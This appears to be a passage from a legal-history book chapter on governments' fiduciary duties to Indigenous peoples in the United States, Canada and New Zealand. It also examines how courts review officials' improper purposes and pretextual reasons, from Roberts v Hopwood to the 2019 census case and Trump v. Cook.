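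## Duties owed to Indigenous peoples and how they were breached, 1831 to 2026

The longest court record of governments as fiduciaries comes from their dealings with Indigenous peoples. Judges in the United States, Canada and New Zealand have held governments liable for mismanaging land and money they controlled on behalf of particular peoples. These peoples rarely chose the government as their trustee, and that government's own courts heard their complaints.

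### A ward without a hearing

In 1828 and 1829 Georgia passed laws that added the Cherokee Nation's territory to its counties and annulled Cherokee law there. Treaties had promised the Cherokees federal protection, but President Andrew Jackson told them he had no power to protect them against Georgia. They sued Georgia directly in the U.S. Supreme Court, which can hear a foreign state's suit against a U.S. state. In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), the Court decided that the Cherokees were not a foreign state and dismissed the case.

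In 1831, Chief Justice John Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian" (reprinted in University of Chicago Press, *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 3 (Indians)*). Unlike a child in the Court of Chancery, however, the tribes had no one to sue on their behalf. The next year the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal government still forced the Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died.

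Davis (2023), in *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*, describes how trusts helped pay for removals like this one. Treaties that Native nations signed under duress placed their assets in funds with the United States as trustee. The government invested the money in banks and in the canals and railways that carried settlers west. A speculator could borrow certificates tied to Native money and use them to buy Native land.

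From 1887 Congress divided many reservations into individual plots, called allotments, and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Kiowa, Comanche and Apache leaders objected that their treaty required the consent of three-quarters of their adult men before they gave up any land. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court answered that allotment was a "mere change in the form of investment", which a trustee may make. A private trustee may change investments, but not without any consent that the terms of the trust require.

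Nagle (2012) argues in *Nothing to Trust* that the government's original duties came from treaties, in which it promised protection in exchange for land. In her view, the courts later replaced those duties with a doctrine based on the supposed racial inferiority of Native people. *Lone Wolf* supports her, since the Court called the tribes an "ignorant and dependent race".

### Trusts in the higher sense

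British courts also relied on the political trust of *Kinloch* to turn claimants away. In *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977), an English judge applied that idea to the Banabans, the people of Ocean Island in the central Pacific.

In 1900 a British company acquired the right to mine phosphate on Banaba for £50 a year. In 1920 Britain, Australia and New Zealand bought the business and ran it through the British Phosphate Commissioners, who sold fertiliser cheaply to farmers. When the Banabans refused to lease more land, a British colonial official could take it and set the royalty. The Banabans depended on him to set a fair royalty, but his government had an interest in keeping it low because it part-owned the business.

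The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, heard the Banabans' two lawsuits over more than 200 days and visited the island. He held that the official had a governmental duty that no court could enforce. He reasoned that a statute giving an official a task does not make the official a trustee, even if there is a conflict of interest. Megarry thought the Crown had treated the Banabans badly enough to bring the matter to the Attorney General's attention, but he could do no more. The governments later offered the Banabans A$10 million without admitting liability.

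The presumption against a trust is reasonable in ordinary administration, because a minister who divides a road budget among towns has to weigh one against another and could not do so as a trustee for each. The Banabans' case was different because they owned the land.

### The American search for a statute

An American tribe that wants damages from the federal government needs the government's consent to be sued, under the rule called sovereign immunity. Congress barred tribes from the Court of Claims in 1863 and gave them general access only in 1946. In between, each tribe needed a special Act of Congress to sue. Consent to be sued does not create a right to money, so the tribe must also find that right in another law.

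The leading case began on the Quinault Reservation in Washington State. The government had divided the reservation into 2,340 plots, mostly 80 acres of heavy forest, and held them in trust for individuals. The Interior Department sold the timber and deducted a fee. In 1971 a group of 1,465 owners sued with the tribe, alleging that the department had sold timber too cheaply, collected nothing for some of it and paid too little interest on the proceeds. The government thought the damages claimed might reach $100 million.

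The owners lost the first round in 1980. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the words "in trust" in the allotment statute created only a "bare" trust, meant to stop the owners from selling their land and to protect them from state taxes. In 1983 they won under other laws, in *Mitchell II*. These laws told the department to consider the owners' "needs and best interests" when it sold timber, and the department's own rules had once covered even the height of the stumps. The Court reasoned that a government with so much control is a fiduciary and must pay damages for a breach. An order covering only future conduct would have been nearly worthless, because many owners did not know where their plots were and a ruined forest takes years to regrow. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the three dissenters, objected that none of these laws mentioned damages.

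The Navajo Nation then tried to apply *Mitchell II* to coal royalties. A 1964 lease paid it at most 37.5 cents a ton, a rate the Interior Secretary could adjust after twenty years. By 1984 that was about 2% of the coal's value, while Congress required at least 12.5% on federal land. An Interior official raised the rate to 20%, and the mining company, Peabody, appealed within the department. Peabody hired a friend of Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, and the friend met Hodel privately. Hodel then had the department withhold its decision on the appeal and urge the two sides to negotiate. The Navajo, who needed the money and did not know about the meeting, accepted 12.5%. They later sued the United States for $600 million.

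In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the Navajo, although a private trustee who secretly helped the other side in a negotiation would have almost no defence. The Court required a "specific rights-creating or duty-imposing" law, and the statute on mineral leases only let the Secretary approve deals that tribes had made themselves. On the same day the Court ruled five to four for the White Mountain Apache, because the government had occupied the buildings of an old fort it held in trust for them and had let the buildings decay. The government can therefore be liable for neglecting property it runs itself, but not for undermining a deal it only has to approve.

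In 2009 the Court unanimously rejected the Navajo's remaining arguments. Peter d'Errico, a lawyer who had worked for Navajo legal services, wrote in ICT, a Native news outlet, that the trust doctrine had become a way of denying that there was a trust. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the result a kind of "trust purgatory", in which federal oversight can protect Native owners from abuse but also adds costs and creates opportunities for mismanagement and graft. *Feds 200, Indians 0* (Phipps 2000) had proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that courts would presume full fiduciary duties unless the government showed otherwise. That would have helped the Navajo, because the government would have had to show that Hodel owed them no duty of loyalty.

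In *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011), the tribe claimed that the U.S. government had invested the tribe's money badly between 1972 and 1992, and sought the legal advice that officials had received. A private trustee usually has to show such advice to the beneficiary, who has in effect paid for it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to the government. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the government takes on trust duties only to the extent that it "expressly accepts" them by statute, and that it has its own interest in federal policy towards the tribes.

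He also observed that these trusts resemble trusts that the settlor can revoke, because Congress sets the terms and can change them even to a tribe's disadvantage. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only dissenter, replied that in managing a tribe's bank balance the government has no legitimate interest except the tribe's. Her argument is persuasive for investments, because it is hard to see how a poor return would serve any national policy. The tribe still won about $21 million in damages in 2013.

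In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023) the tribe wanted the government to assess its water needs, make a plan to meet them and perhaps build pipelines and wells, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023). It did not seek damages. The Court accepted that the treaty of 1868, which set up the reservation, had reserved the necessary water. But it held by five to four that nothing in the treaty required the government to take active steps to secure it, as the University of Colorado's *Continuing Challenges in the Wake of the Supreme Court's Arizona v. Navajo* (2023) explains. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the Navajo were mainly asking their trustee to find out what water it held for them. A private trustee who refused to tell a child how much money was in the child's fund would soon be removed.

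Faucher (2025), in *Protection or Indifference*, expects the ruling to seriously affect the trust responsibility in general. Wood (2014) had already complained, in *Tribal Trustees in Climate Crisis*, that courts treated the trust as little more than a duty to obey statutes written with the majority of society in mind.

### An account that nobody could give

When the government leased an allotted plot, it collected the rent or royalties and credited them to the owner's account. By the 1990s it held about 300,000 of these accounts. Many were for tiny shares, because each plot was divided among more heirs with every generation. In June 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued on behalf of the account holders. She asked for an accounting, a statement of what a trustee has received and paid out. Congress had confirmed in 1994 that the department owed one.

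The department could not produce it, because it had lost or never kept many of the records. The Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of documents during the suit. In 1999 Judge Royce Lamberth held two Cabinet secretaries in contempt and found that the government had breached its duties. Phipps notes that one of them, Bruce Babbitt, acknowledged the failures but said the problems began before any current official took office.

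An appeals court upheld the main ruling in 2001. In 2006 it removed Lamberth from the case because his opinions had become so hostile to the department that he no longer appeared impartial. His successor, James Robertson, decided in 2008 that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide. The plaintiffs wanted $47 billion, and he awarded $455.6 million. The appeals court reversed that award as well.

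The two sides settled in December 2009 for $3.4 billion. Congress approved the settlement a year later, and the first payments went out in December 2012, more than sixteen years after the suit began and fourteen months after Cobell's death. Only about $1.5 billion was for the account holders' claims. The other $1.9 billion was for buying small shares of land from willing owners and transferring them to the tribes, so it was closer to a purchase price than to compensation.

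Nobody established how much money was missing. Courts usually resolve doubts against a private trustee who has kept poor records, but here the poor records mostly made the plaintiffs' losses harder to prove. Even so, the suit made it risky for the government to fight similar ones. In 2014, the government paid the Navajo Nation $554 million to settle claims about the tribe's funds and resources. In May 2025, the Wichita and Washoe tribes sued for an accounting of tribal trust money spent on the boarding schools where the government had sent Native children.

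### A golf course in Vancouver

Canadian law developed from a single lease. By the 1950s, the Musqueam reserve in Vancouver included some of the most valuable undeveloped land in the city. The Musqueam could not lease it to outsiders themselves. They had to surrender it to the Crown, which would then lease it for their benefit.

The Shaughnessy Heights Golf Club wanted 162 acres of the Musqueam band's land. In October 1957 federal officials described a lease to the band's members, who voted to surrender the land. The surrender document left the terms of the lease to the Crown. In January 1958 the Crown signed a 75-year lease, and the trial judge later compared its terms with those the members had understood.

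| Term | What the Musqueam understood | What the Crown signed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the first 15 years | $29,000 a year | $29,000 a year |
| Later rent reviews | Every 10 years | Every 15 years |
| Limit on increases | None | 15% at the first review |
| Early exit for the club | Not mentioned | At the end of any 15-year period |
| Buildings and improvements | No mention of removal | The club could remove them |

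Under the cap, the rent could not exceed $33,350 a year until 1988, however much land prices in Vancouver rose. The Musqueam did not get a copy of the lease until 1970. Chief Delbert Guerin and other members sued in 1975, and the Crown argued that any trust was a political one.

In *Guerin v. The Queen* (1984) the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected that defence, though the judges gave different reasons. Justice Brian Dickson, whose opinion became the leading one, distinguished the case from the soldiers' claim in *Kinloch* and the Banabans' claims to royalties. He thought those claimants depended entirely on what a government had granted them, whereas the Musqueam had an interest in their land before there was a Crown in British Columbia. By forcing the Musqueam to deal through it, the Crown had taken on discretion over that interest, and equity would supervise how the Crown used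 that discretion. Dickson called the Crown's duty "in the nature of a private law duty". When the club refused the terms that the Musqueam had approved, the officials should have gone back to the Musqueam and asked what to do.

The trial judge had found that the club would never have accepted the Musqueam's terms. He concluded that the Musqueam would have kept the land and later leased it for housing, which had become far more profitable, so he based their loss on that lease rather than on the difference between two golf leases. He allowed for the uncertainties and awarded $10 million, and the Supreme Court restored that award. The result is similar to *Keech v. Sandford* in its strictness about consent, but the Musqueam recovered their own loss because the Crown had made no profit to hand over.

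### Which duty the Crown owes

Later Canadian cases have kept the duty but limited it to particular interests. In *Wewaykum* (2002), two bands on the coast of British Columbia each claimed the other's reserve, partly because of a misplaced ditto mark in an official list. The Supreme Court held that the Crown owes no fiduciary duty "at large". While creating the reserves, the Crown owed the bands loyalty, good faith, disclosure and ordinary prudence. Once the reserves existed, it also had to protect the bands' interest in them from exploitation. Both bands lost, since the Crown could not favour one over the other and each had long accepted the reserve it had.

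*Manitoba Metis Federation* (2013) concerned 1.4 million acres that Canada had promised in 1870 to the children of the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. Officials took more than a decade to distribute the land, while settlers arrived in large numbers. The Court found no fiduciary duty, because Canada had promised plots to individuals and the promise did not rest on land that the Métis already held in common. But it found that the government had breached the honour of the Crown, a principle that required it to carry out a constitutional promise diligently. The Métis won a declaration of this breach but no money.

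*Southwind* (2021) did find a fiduciary duty, and it gave the clearest account of how to compensate for a breach. In 1929 a dam that supplied power to Winnipeg began to flood the reserve of the Lac Seul First Nation in Ontario. The water covered almost a fifth of the reserve. Canada had neither obtained the nation's consent nor expropriated the land, and the nation received about $72,500 in 1943. The trial judge awarded $30 million but valued the flooded land at $1.29 an acre, the price of an expropriation in 1929.

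The Supreme Court ordered, by eight votes to one, that the compensation be recalculated. Equitable compensation must restore the opportunity the beneficiary lost, and a court may use hindsight to value that opportunity. Canada should have negotiated a price based on the land's value to a hydroelectric project, so the nation was entitled to that price. It could be much higher than the land's old price, and having to pay it removes much of the incentive to take land first and pay the old price later.

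In *Restoule* (2024), the Court again relied on the honour of the Crown. Under two treaties of 1850, the Anishinaabe gave up a vast territory north of Lakes Huron and Superior for a yearly payment, which the Crown would raise if the land produced enough revenue. The payment has been $4 a person since 1875. The Court unanimously found no fiduciary duty, because the treaties had created the payment and the Crown had never undertaken to put the Anishinaabe's interests first in deciding on increases. But it held that the Crown had to consider increases honourably and diligently, and had failed to do so, leaving the Anishinaabe with an "empty shell of a treaty promise".

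The Huron group had already settled for $10 billion. The Court gave the governments six months to propose a sum for the Superior group. In early 2025 the governments set it at $3.6 billion, and the First Nations went back to court to challenge the figure. These sums are far larger than the award in *Guerin*, so a claimant may recover more by relying on the honour of the Crown than on a fiduciary duty.

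A claim under either heading can still fail because it was brought too late. In 2024 the Supreme Court agreed that Canada had given the Blood Tribe in Alberta 162.5 square miles less than an 1877 treaty required, but held that the tribe had sued too late and granted only a declaration. From 1927 to 1951 it was a crime in Canada to raise money for such claims without official permission.

### The Nelson tenths

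New Zealand's Supreme Court adopted the approach of *Guerin* in *Proprietors of Wakatū v Attorney-General* (2017). In 1845 the Crown granted a colonising company 151,000 acres around Nelson, at the top of the South Island. The Crown was to reserve one tenth, or 15,100 acres, for the Māori owners, as well as their villages, burial grounds and gardens, but it set aside only 5,100 acres.

The Crown relied on the political trust cases, but the majority held that it owed an enforceable fiduciary duty to reserve the full tenth and to leave out the occupied land. As in Canada, the property had belonged to identifiable people before the Crown took control of it. The Court sent the case back for a trial on breach and remedy, and in 2024 the High Court ruled largely in favour of the owners' descendants. The Crown appealed, but in December 2025, 180 years after the grant, it settled and agreed to return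 about 3,000 hectares and pay NZ$420 million.

### What made a duty enforceable

The successful fiduciary claims all concerned specific property, such as a forest, a bank account or land in Vancouver. The beneficiaries were a defined group, and the government had taken over decisions they would otherwise have made themselves. In Canada and New Zealand, their interest in the property also predated the government's promise. In the United States, they needed a statute or regulation that spelled out the government's role. Claimants everywhere needed a court with the power to hear their claims, which American tribes generally lacked until 1946.

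Claims have usually failed when Indigenous peoples asked the government to provide something, as the Navajo did with water, or when the government could point to other groups it had to consider. The government therefore has an enforceable duty to manage certain assets loyally, but not to govern Indigenous peoples well.

The legal scholars Kirsty Gover and Nicole Roughan conclude that the enforceable duties are private-law duties. They think judges cause confusion by calling the relationship unique and the duties merely similar to those in private law. In their view, these duties are useful to Indigenous peoples because the state does not owe them to its subjects in general. If it did, it would have to balance everyone's interests, and the golfers' interests could then outweigh those of the Musqueam. Gover and Roughan therefore reject these cases as a model for a wider theory of the state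 as fiduciary.

Their reading fits Dickson's opinion and the pattern of results. It fits less well with the source of the Crown's power, because no private trustee could have passed a law forbidding the Musqueam to lease their land to anyone else.

Fox-Decent's *Fashioning legal authority from power* starts from that public power. The usual Canadian explanation is that the Crown became a fiduciary by standing between First Nations and settlers who wanted their land, and some add that First Nations gave up their sovereignty in return for protection. Fox-Decent finds no convincing evidence of such an exchange, because First Nations did not intend to surrender their sovereignty when they signed treaties. He argues that the Supreme Court of Canada imposed fiduciary duties to legitimise the sovereignty that the Crown had simply asserted. This would explain why the Court examined the golf lease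 so strictly but did not ask how the Crown had acquired the power to sign it. His argument concerns the purpose of the duties, so it could be true even if Gover and Roughan are right about the duties' legal form.

Davis is more sceptical that fiduciary law protects the weaker party. He recounts how the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša investigated Oklahoma in 1923, where county judges declared Native landowners incompetent and appointed their own friends as paid guardians. The report she co-wrote described "legalized plunder". These guardians were fiduciaries under ordinary private law, supervised by a court, but their private-law duties did not protect the landowners when the judge was part of the scheme. Davis thinks fiduciary law has served both autonomy and domination, and that people under it have sometimes turned it to their own use.

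One of his examples is Nauru, a Pacific island whose phosphate the British Phosphate Commissioners also mined. After the First World War, Australia administered the island under a League of Nations mandate, which the League's Covenant called a "sacred trust of civilization". Nauru later sued Australia in the International Court of Justice over the damage from mining, citing the terms of the mandate and of the United Nations trusteeship that followed it. Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million. Nauru could sue because it had become an independent state in 1968, which Banaba never did.

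## Courts that ask why an official acted, 1925 to 2026

The Musqueam won in *Guerin* because the Crown had taken control of land that was already theirs. Most people who object to an official decision have no such property at stake, but they can often ask a court to set the decision aside on the ground that the official made it for the wrong reason. English judges took this ground largely from the law of trusts.

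### Fraud on a power

Suppose the woman with £300,000 had left it to her three grandchildren in whatever shares her friend thought best. He gives everything to the eldest, who has privately agreed to lend him half. The will lets him favour one grandchild, but a court of equity would still treat the gift as void, because he used the power to get himself a loan. Lawyers call this a fraud on a power, even if nobody lied. In *Aleyn v Belchier* (1758), a husband had a power to provide for his wife after his death. He used it on terms that sent part of the money to his own creditors, and the court set the arrangement aside.

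This is the proper-purposes rule, under which a power may be used only for the purposes for which it was given. The rule does not require the friend to choose wisely. If he gives everything to the eldest because he wrongly thinks she is the neediest, the gift is still valid.

Judges were applying similar ideas to town councils by the nineteenth century. In 1840 Lord Cottenham held members of the Leeds corporation liable, as its "agents and trustees", for giving away its property. Lord Bingham relied on that case in the House of Lords in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), which English lawyers usually call *Porter v Magill*. He also quoted a textbook's statement that Parliament confers public powers "as it were upon trust", so that they are valid only when used as Parliament presumably intended. On this view, the statute plays the role of a settlor's instructions to a trustee.

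French courts arrived at much the same rule without a law of trusts to borrow from. They call the fault *détournement de pouvoir*, the diversion of a power. In the *Pariset* case of 1875, a prefect had used his safety powers to close a match factory so that the state, which was taking over the match industry, would not have to compensate the owner. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the order.

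### Wages in Poplar and fares in London

In 1921 and 1922 the council of Poplar, a poor borough in east London, paid every adult employee, man or woman, at least £4 a week. The law let the council pay whatever wages it "may think fit". But prices were falling and £4 was well above the market rate, particularly for women. The district auditor disallowed £5,000 of the spending and ordered the councillors to repay it themselves.

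The House of Lords upheld the district auditor in *Roberts v Hopwood* (1925). Lord Atkinson said that a council stands towards its ratepayers, the people who pay local property tax, "somewhat in the position of trustees or managers of the property of others". He accused the councillors of being guided by "eccentric principles of socialistic philanthropy" and a "feminist ambition" for equal wages.

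Ratepayers won again in *Bromley v Greater London Council*, which the Lords decided in December 1981 and the law reports published in 1983. Labour had won control of the Greater London Council after promising to cut bus and Underground fares by a quarter. It cut the fares and charged the boroughs for the cost. Under central government rules, the extra spending also lost London a large part of its grant, which nearly doubled the burden on ratepayers. The Lords unanimously held the cut unlawful. They read a duty to run "economic" transport as requiring something like business principles, and held that the council had breached a fiduciary duty to ratepayers by putting so much of the cost on them.

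Critics such as the legal scholar J. A. G. Griffith thought that judges were overriding policies they disliked. Voters elect councils partly to decide how much to take from some people for the benefit of others, and a trustee for the ratepayers could hardly do that. Londoners had also voted for the party that promised the fare cut. The best reply is that businesses paid much of the rates and had no vote, so an election gave them little protection. That is a reason to make a council consider their interests, but it does not show how much weight those interests should get against passengers' interests.

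I think the objection is decisive against Lord Atkinson's reasoning. Nobody suggested that the Poplar councillors were enriching themselves or hiding their aims. They thought a public employer should pay a decent wage, and the judges thought the wage was too high. In both cases, the idea of "fiduciary duty" led the courts to examine the amount of the spending instead of its purpose.

### A restaurant licence and a milk price

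Frank Roncarelli, a Jehovah's Witness, ran a restaurant in Montreal. In the 1940s he put up bail for about 380 fellow believers whom the police had arrested for handing out religious literature. Quebec's Premier, Maurice Duplessis, encouraged the head of the province's liquor commission to cancel the restaurant's licence and never give Roncarelli another. The statute let the commission cancel licences "at its discretion".

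In *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959) the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Duplessis to pay about $33,000 out of his own pocket. Justice Ivan Rand wrote that there is "no such thing as absolute and untrammelled 'discretion'". The legislature had created the licensing power to regulate the sale of alcohol, and Roncarelli's willingness to post bail had nothing to do with that purpose. The court could apply the purpose test without deciding how many licences Quebec should issue.

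*Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968) applied the test to a British minister. Dairy farmers near London said that the Milk Marketing Board underpaid them, but farmers from other regions could outvote them on the board. A statute let the minister send such complaints to a committee. He refused, partly because he would be expected to act if the committee agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy of the Act, which did not include sparing him embarrassment. The court could only require him to decide for proper reasons. He then referred the complaint and the committee upheld it, but he declined to change the price.

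### Homes for votes

*Porter v Magill* arose from the May 1986 election to Westminster City Council, which cut the Conservative majority from 26 seats to 4. The council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and her deputy, David Weeks, wanted a larger majority by 1990. Their group chose eight marginal wards and set a target of 2,200 more Conservative voters there. One method was to sell council homes as they fell vacant instead of letting them again, because the group thought owner-occupiers were more likely to vote Conservative. It wanted 250 such sales a year across the eight wards.

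In May 1987 a barrister advised that the council could not lawfully aim home sales at marginal wards. The group then moved to a city-wide policy, with a target of 500 sales a year so that 250 would still come from the eight marginal wards. Nobody asked the barrister whether the new policy was lawful. The housing committee later earmarked 74% of the eligible homes in those wards and 28% elsewhere.

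Lord Bingham accepted that politicians may hope a good policy will win them votes, and called that ambition "the life blood of democracy". But they may not use a public power in order to get votes. The House of Lords restored the finding that Porter and Weeks had committed wilful misconduct, because both knew the purpose was unlawful, and they were liable to the council for the loss they had caused.

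The auditor first put that loss at about £31.67 million, which later corrections reduced to £26.462 million. Two items caused most of the argument:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Discounts to buyers, below the market value of the empty homes | £15.476 million |
| Extra cost of housing homeless people | £4.237 million |

The policy led to the sale of 618 homes, so the discount averaged about £25,000. Suppose the council sold a flat for £60,000 that was worth £90,000 empty and £35,000 with a council tenant in it. The auditor would count a loss of £30,000. Lord Justice Robert Walker, in the Court of Appeal, would have counted none, because the council received more than the flat was worth as social housing. The Lords preferred the auditor's method, because a council that wanted to replace the flat would have to pay £90,000.

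Walker also suspected double counting. If the council should have kept the flat for tenants, it could not also have sold it at full price. Lord Hope saw considerable force in this, but he left the figure unchanged because nobody had established the facts needed to correct it.

An account of profits would have been useless against Porter, because her gain was in votes. She settled for £12.3 million in 2004. By then Parliament had repealed the auditors' power to issue such certificates, and a council must now sue under the general law to recover its money.

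### When an official has two reasons

The auditor in Westminster found that electoral advantage was the "dominant" consideration. The Divisional Court, which heard the first appeal, said it had "substantially influenced" the decision. Porter lost on either test, but in other cases the choice of test can change the result.

Imagine a mayor who has to close one of a town's two swimming pools. She closes the east pool, which costs more to run. She also has a grudge against the club that swims there, because its chairman once stood against her. Courts have used three tests for a decision like this:

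- **Dominant purpose:** the closure is unlawful if the grudge was her main reason.
- **But-for cause:** it is unlawful if she would not have closed the east pool without the grudge.
- **Material influence:** it is unlawful if the grudge played a real part, even if she would have closed the pool anyway.

| The mayor's state of mind | Dominant purpose | But-for cause | Material influence |
|---|---|---|---|
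| Cost was her main reason, but the grudge tipped the balance | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Cost was her main reason and was enough by itself | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| The grudge was her main reason, but cost alone would have been enough | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |

A 1905 House of Lords decision supports the first test. It allowed Westminster to build underground lavatories with a subway that people could use to cross the street, because the lavatories were the primary object. Lord Sumption favoured the but-for test in *Eclairs Group v JKX Oil & Gas* (2015), a case about company directors, though most of the court left the point open. In the 1980s an English judge applied the material influence test against an education authority whose publicity campaign was meant to persuade the public as well as inform it.

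The material influence test comes closest to the strictness of *Keech v. Sandford*, and it suits cases of a grudge or a bribe. It is harder to apply when the alleged motive is winning votes. As one appeal judge in the Westminster case remarked, most political decisions carry "an electoral price tag", and a politician can know how a decision will affect votes without being swayed by it. The but-for test avoids this problem, but it gives every official the easy defence that she would have made the same decision anyway.

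### The American rules on stated reasons

American courts mostly review the reasons an agency gives and rarely look behind them. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a case about fiduciaries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had ruled against managers who bought their own company's stock during a reorganisation, because it thought judges' decisions on fiduciary duty required it to. The SEC had misread those decisions, and the Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the agency had not relied on. The SEC then reached the same result using its own statutory authority, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

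Under the second doctrine, hard-look review, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. In 1983 the Court used it against a regulator that had scrapped a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without properly considering whether to require airbags alone.

Under the presumption of regularity, courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of its procedure, its record and its reasons (Kranz 2025, *When Government Gets It Right*). In *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Court said that judges should not probe the mental processes of a cabinet secretary, any more than they would put another judge on the stand. A challenger who wants evidence from outside the record needs a strong showing of bad faith.

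The U.S. Supreme Court applied these doctrines together in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau advised him to rely on existing government records instead, and predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. Ross replied that the Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of 35 million people without the question, but only 13.8 million with it. Chief Justice Roberts and the four other conservatives held that his choice was reasonable.

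Roberts then sided with the four liberal justices instead, finding that the Voting Rights Act had not been the real reason for the citizenship question. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees With Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added* quotes the finding that Ross's department had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request" from the Justice Department "or any other willing agency". If courts accepted contrived reasons, Roberts wrote, judicial review would be an "empty ritual". Justice Alito objected that judges had no authority to ask whether the stated reasons were Ross's "only reasons or his real reasons", as WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports. The Court sent the decision back to the department, which dropped the question because the forms had to be printed.

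Ross could therefore have asked the question lawfully if he had given a reason that was both true and permissible. The Court never decided what his true reason was.

### Pretext in 2025 and 2026

Lower courts have since become much more willing to disbelieve the government. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* counts 90 cases by March 2026 in which courts distrusted the second Trump administration's factual claims. In one, the Education Department said mass layoffs were meant to improve efficiency, although officials had said publicly they wanted to close the department. The judge ordered the department to complete its record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. According to ProPublica, judges appointed by presidents of both parties, including Trump, have questioned the presumption of regularity.

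The extent of the change is unclear. Ninety cases is a large number for a doctrine that courts rarely set aside before, but the count doesn't show how often courts now do so, and some rulings did not last. The Washington Examiner's *Appellate court rejections in Trump cases highlight mounting tension in the judiciary* found at least 11 reversals by appeals courts after January 2026. The Supreme Court had also let the Education Department's layoffs go ahead in July 2025 while the case continued.

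The Court came closest to the issue in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an accusation of mortgage fraud. The Court ruled for her on procedural grounds, but Roberts wrote that the key question would be whether the charge truly implied unfitness or was a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. He added that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He had used the same line against Ross. Now he applied it to a President, two years after the Court barred judges from considering a President's motives when deciding which of his acts are official.

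In *Cooking Up A Mess*, published in The New Digest, Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule attacks this passage. He points out that the statute behind the census ruling does not bind the President. He also thinks courts should ask only whether the stated reasons are adequate, and he warns that if judges call a President's decisions pretextual, the President may start calling their decisions pretextual too. The warning is serious, but his test would have let Ross's invented reason stand, since the Court had found it adequate.

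The protection may be thin in any case. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) suggests that a President could find a minor fault, hold a hearing run by loyal subordinates, and reach the same result.

### Criddle's theory and Bernick's extension

Evan Criddle argued in *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law* (2006) that American administrative law already treats agencies as fiduciaries, and should. In *Fiduciary Administration* (2010) he listed their duties as purposefulness, fairness, integrity, solicitude, reasonableness and transparency. Courts enforce purposefulness through the ban on improper purposes, reasonableness through hard-look review, and transparency through *Chenery*, which requires an agency to disclose the basis of its decision.

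Criddle used the theory to challenge the view, held by many scholars, that unelected regulators needed close control by the President, who could stand in for the will of the people. He argued that voters have no settled preferences on most regulatory questions, and that even when they have them, Presidents don't reliably represent the majority. He proposed "fiduciary representation", in which an agency represents people by deliberating carefully about their welfare. On this view, Congress may sometimes serve the public better by giving the last word to an unelected administrator. The Supreme Court instead favored presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

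In *Faithful Execution*, Evan Bernick uses the Take Care Clause to extend the idea to the President, though he does not accept all of Criddle's theory. He sees *Chenery* as related to the rule against delegation. If Congress entrusts a decision to an agency's experts, the agency's lawyers may not supply the reasons later, because they would then be making the decision themselves. He would have judges apply a version of *Chenery* to a President who acts personally, formally directs an action or takes credit for one. He would keep the courts' usual reluctance to review a decision not to enforce the law against a particular party.

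Bernick concludes that courts should have upheld Obama's deferral of deportations. He would have struck down Trump's travel bans because the evidence linking them to national security was so weak that a judge could infer bad faith. The Supreme Court had upheld the third ban in 2018, accepting a security justification that was plausible on its face.

The theory describes the proper-purposes rule well, at least in England, where the rule clearly descends from equity. It is less convincing about the duty to give reasons. English trustees generally do not have to tell beneficiaries why they exercised a discretion as they did, so *Chenery* requires more of an agency than trust law requires of a trustee. The French rule against diverting a power also shows that a legal system can police officials' purposes without treating officials as trustees. Criddle can answer that public officials need stricter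 duties because their subjects cannot leave, but then the strictness comes from the nature of public power, not from private law. Leib and Galoob later tested his theory against their own account of loyalty.

### Officials who write their own record

In March 1987 Westminster's city solicitor told Porter that the way to survive a legal challenge was to "devise legitimate arguments" and consider all the consequences. Read generously, this was advice to decide properly, but it also describes how to defeat judicial review. An official who knows that a judge will read the file can commission a study beforehand, keep the real discussion out of writing, and sign a memorandum that a sincere official might have signed.

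Courts can detect when the reasons an official puts on file do not match the facts. In Westminster, the percentages revealed the policy's purpose, because no housing need explained the gap between the marginal wards and the rest. The order of events revealed the mismatch in Ross's case, because his department had been looking for a request before it received one. Giving no reasons does not always protect an official either, because the judges in *Padfield* said they could infer from a minister's silence that he had no good reasons.

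Courts mostly cannot detect a bad motive when an honest official might have made the same decision and the people who know about the motive are discreet. Just Security attributes many recent findings of pretext to senior officials, including the President, who announced their aims in public while their agencies gave technical reasons. Challengers would have had much less evidence if those officials had been discreet. A rise in such findings may therefore reflect more pretext, less discretion, or judges who are quicker to look for pretext, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

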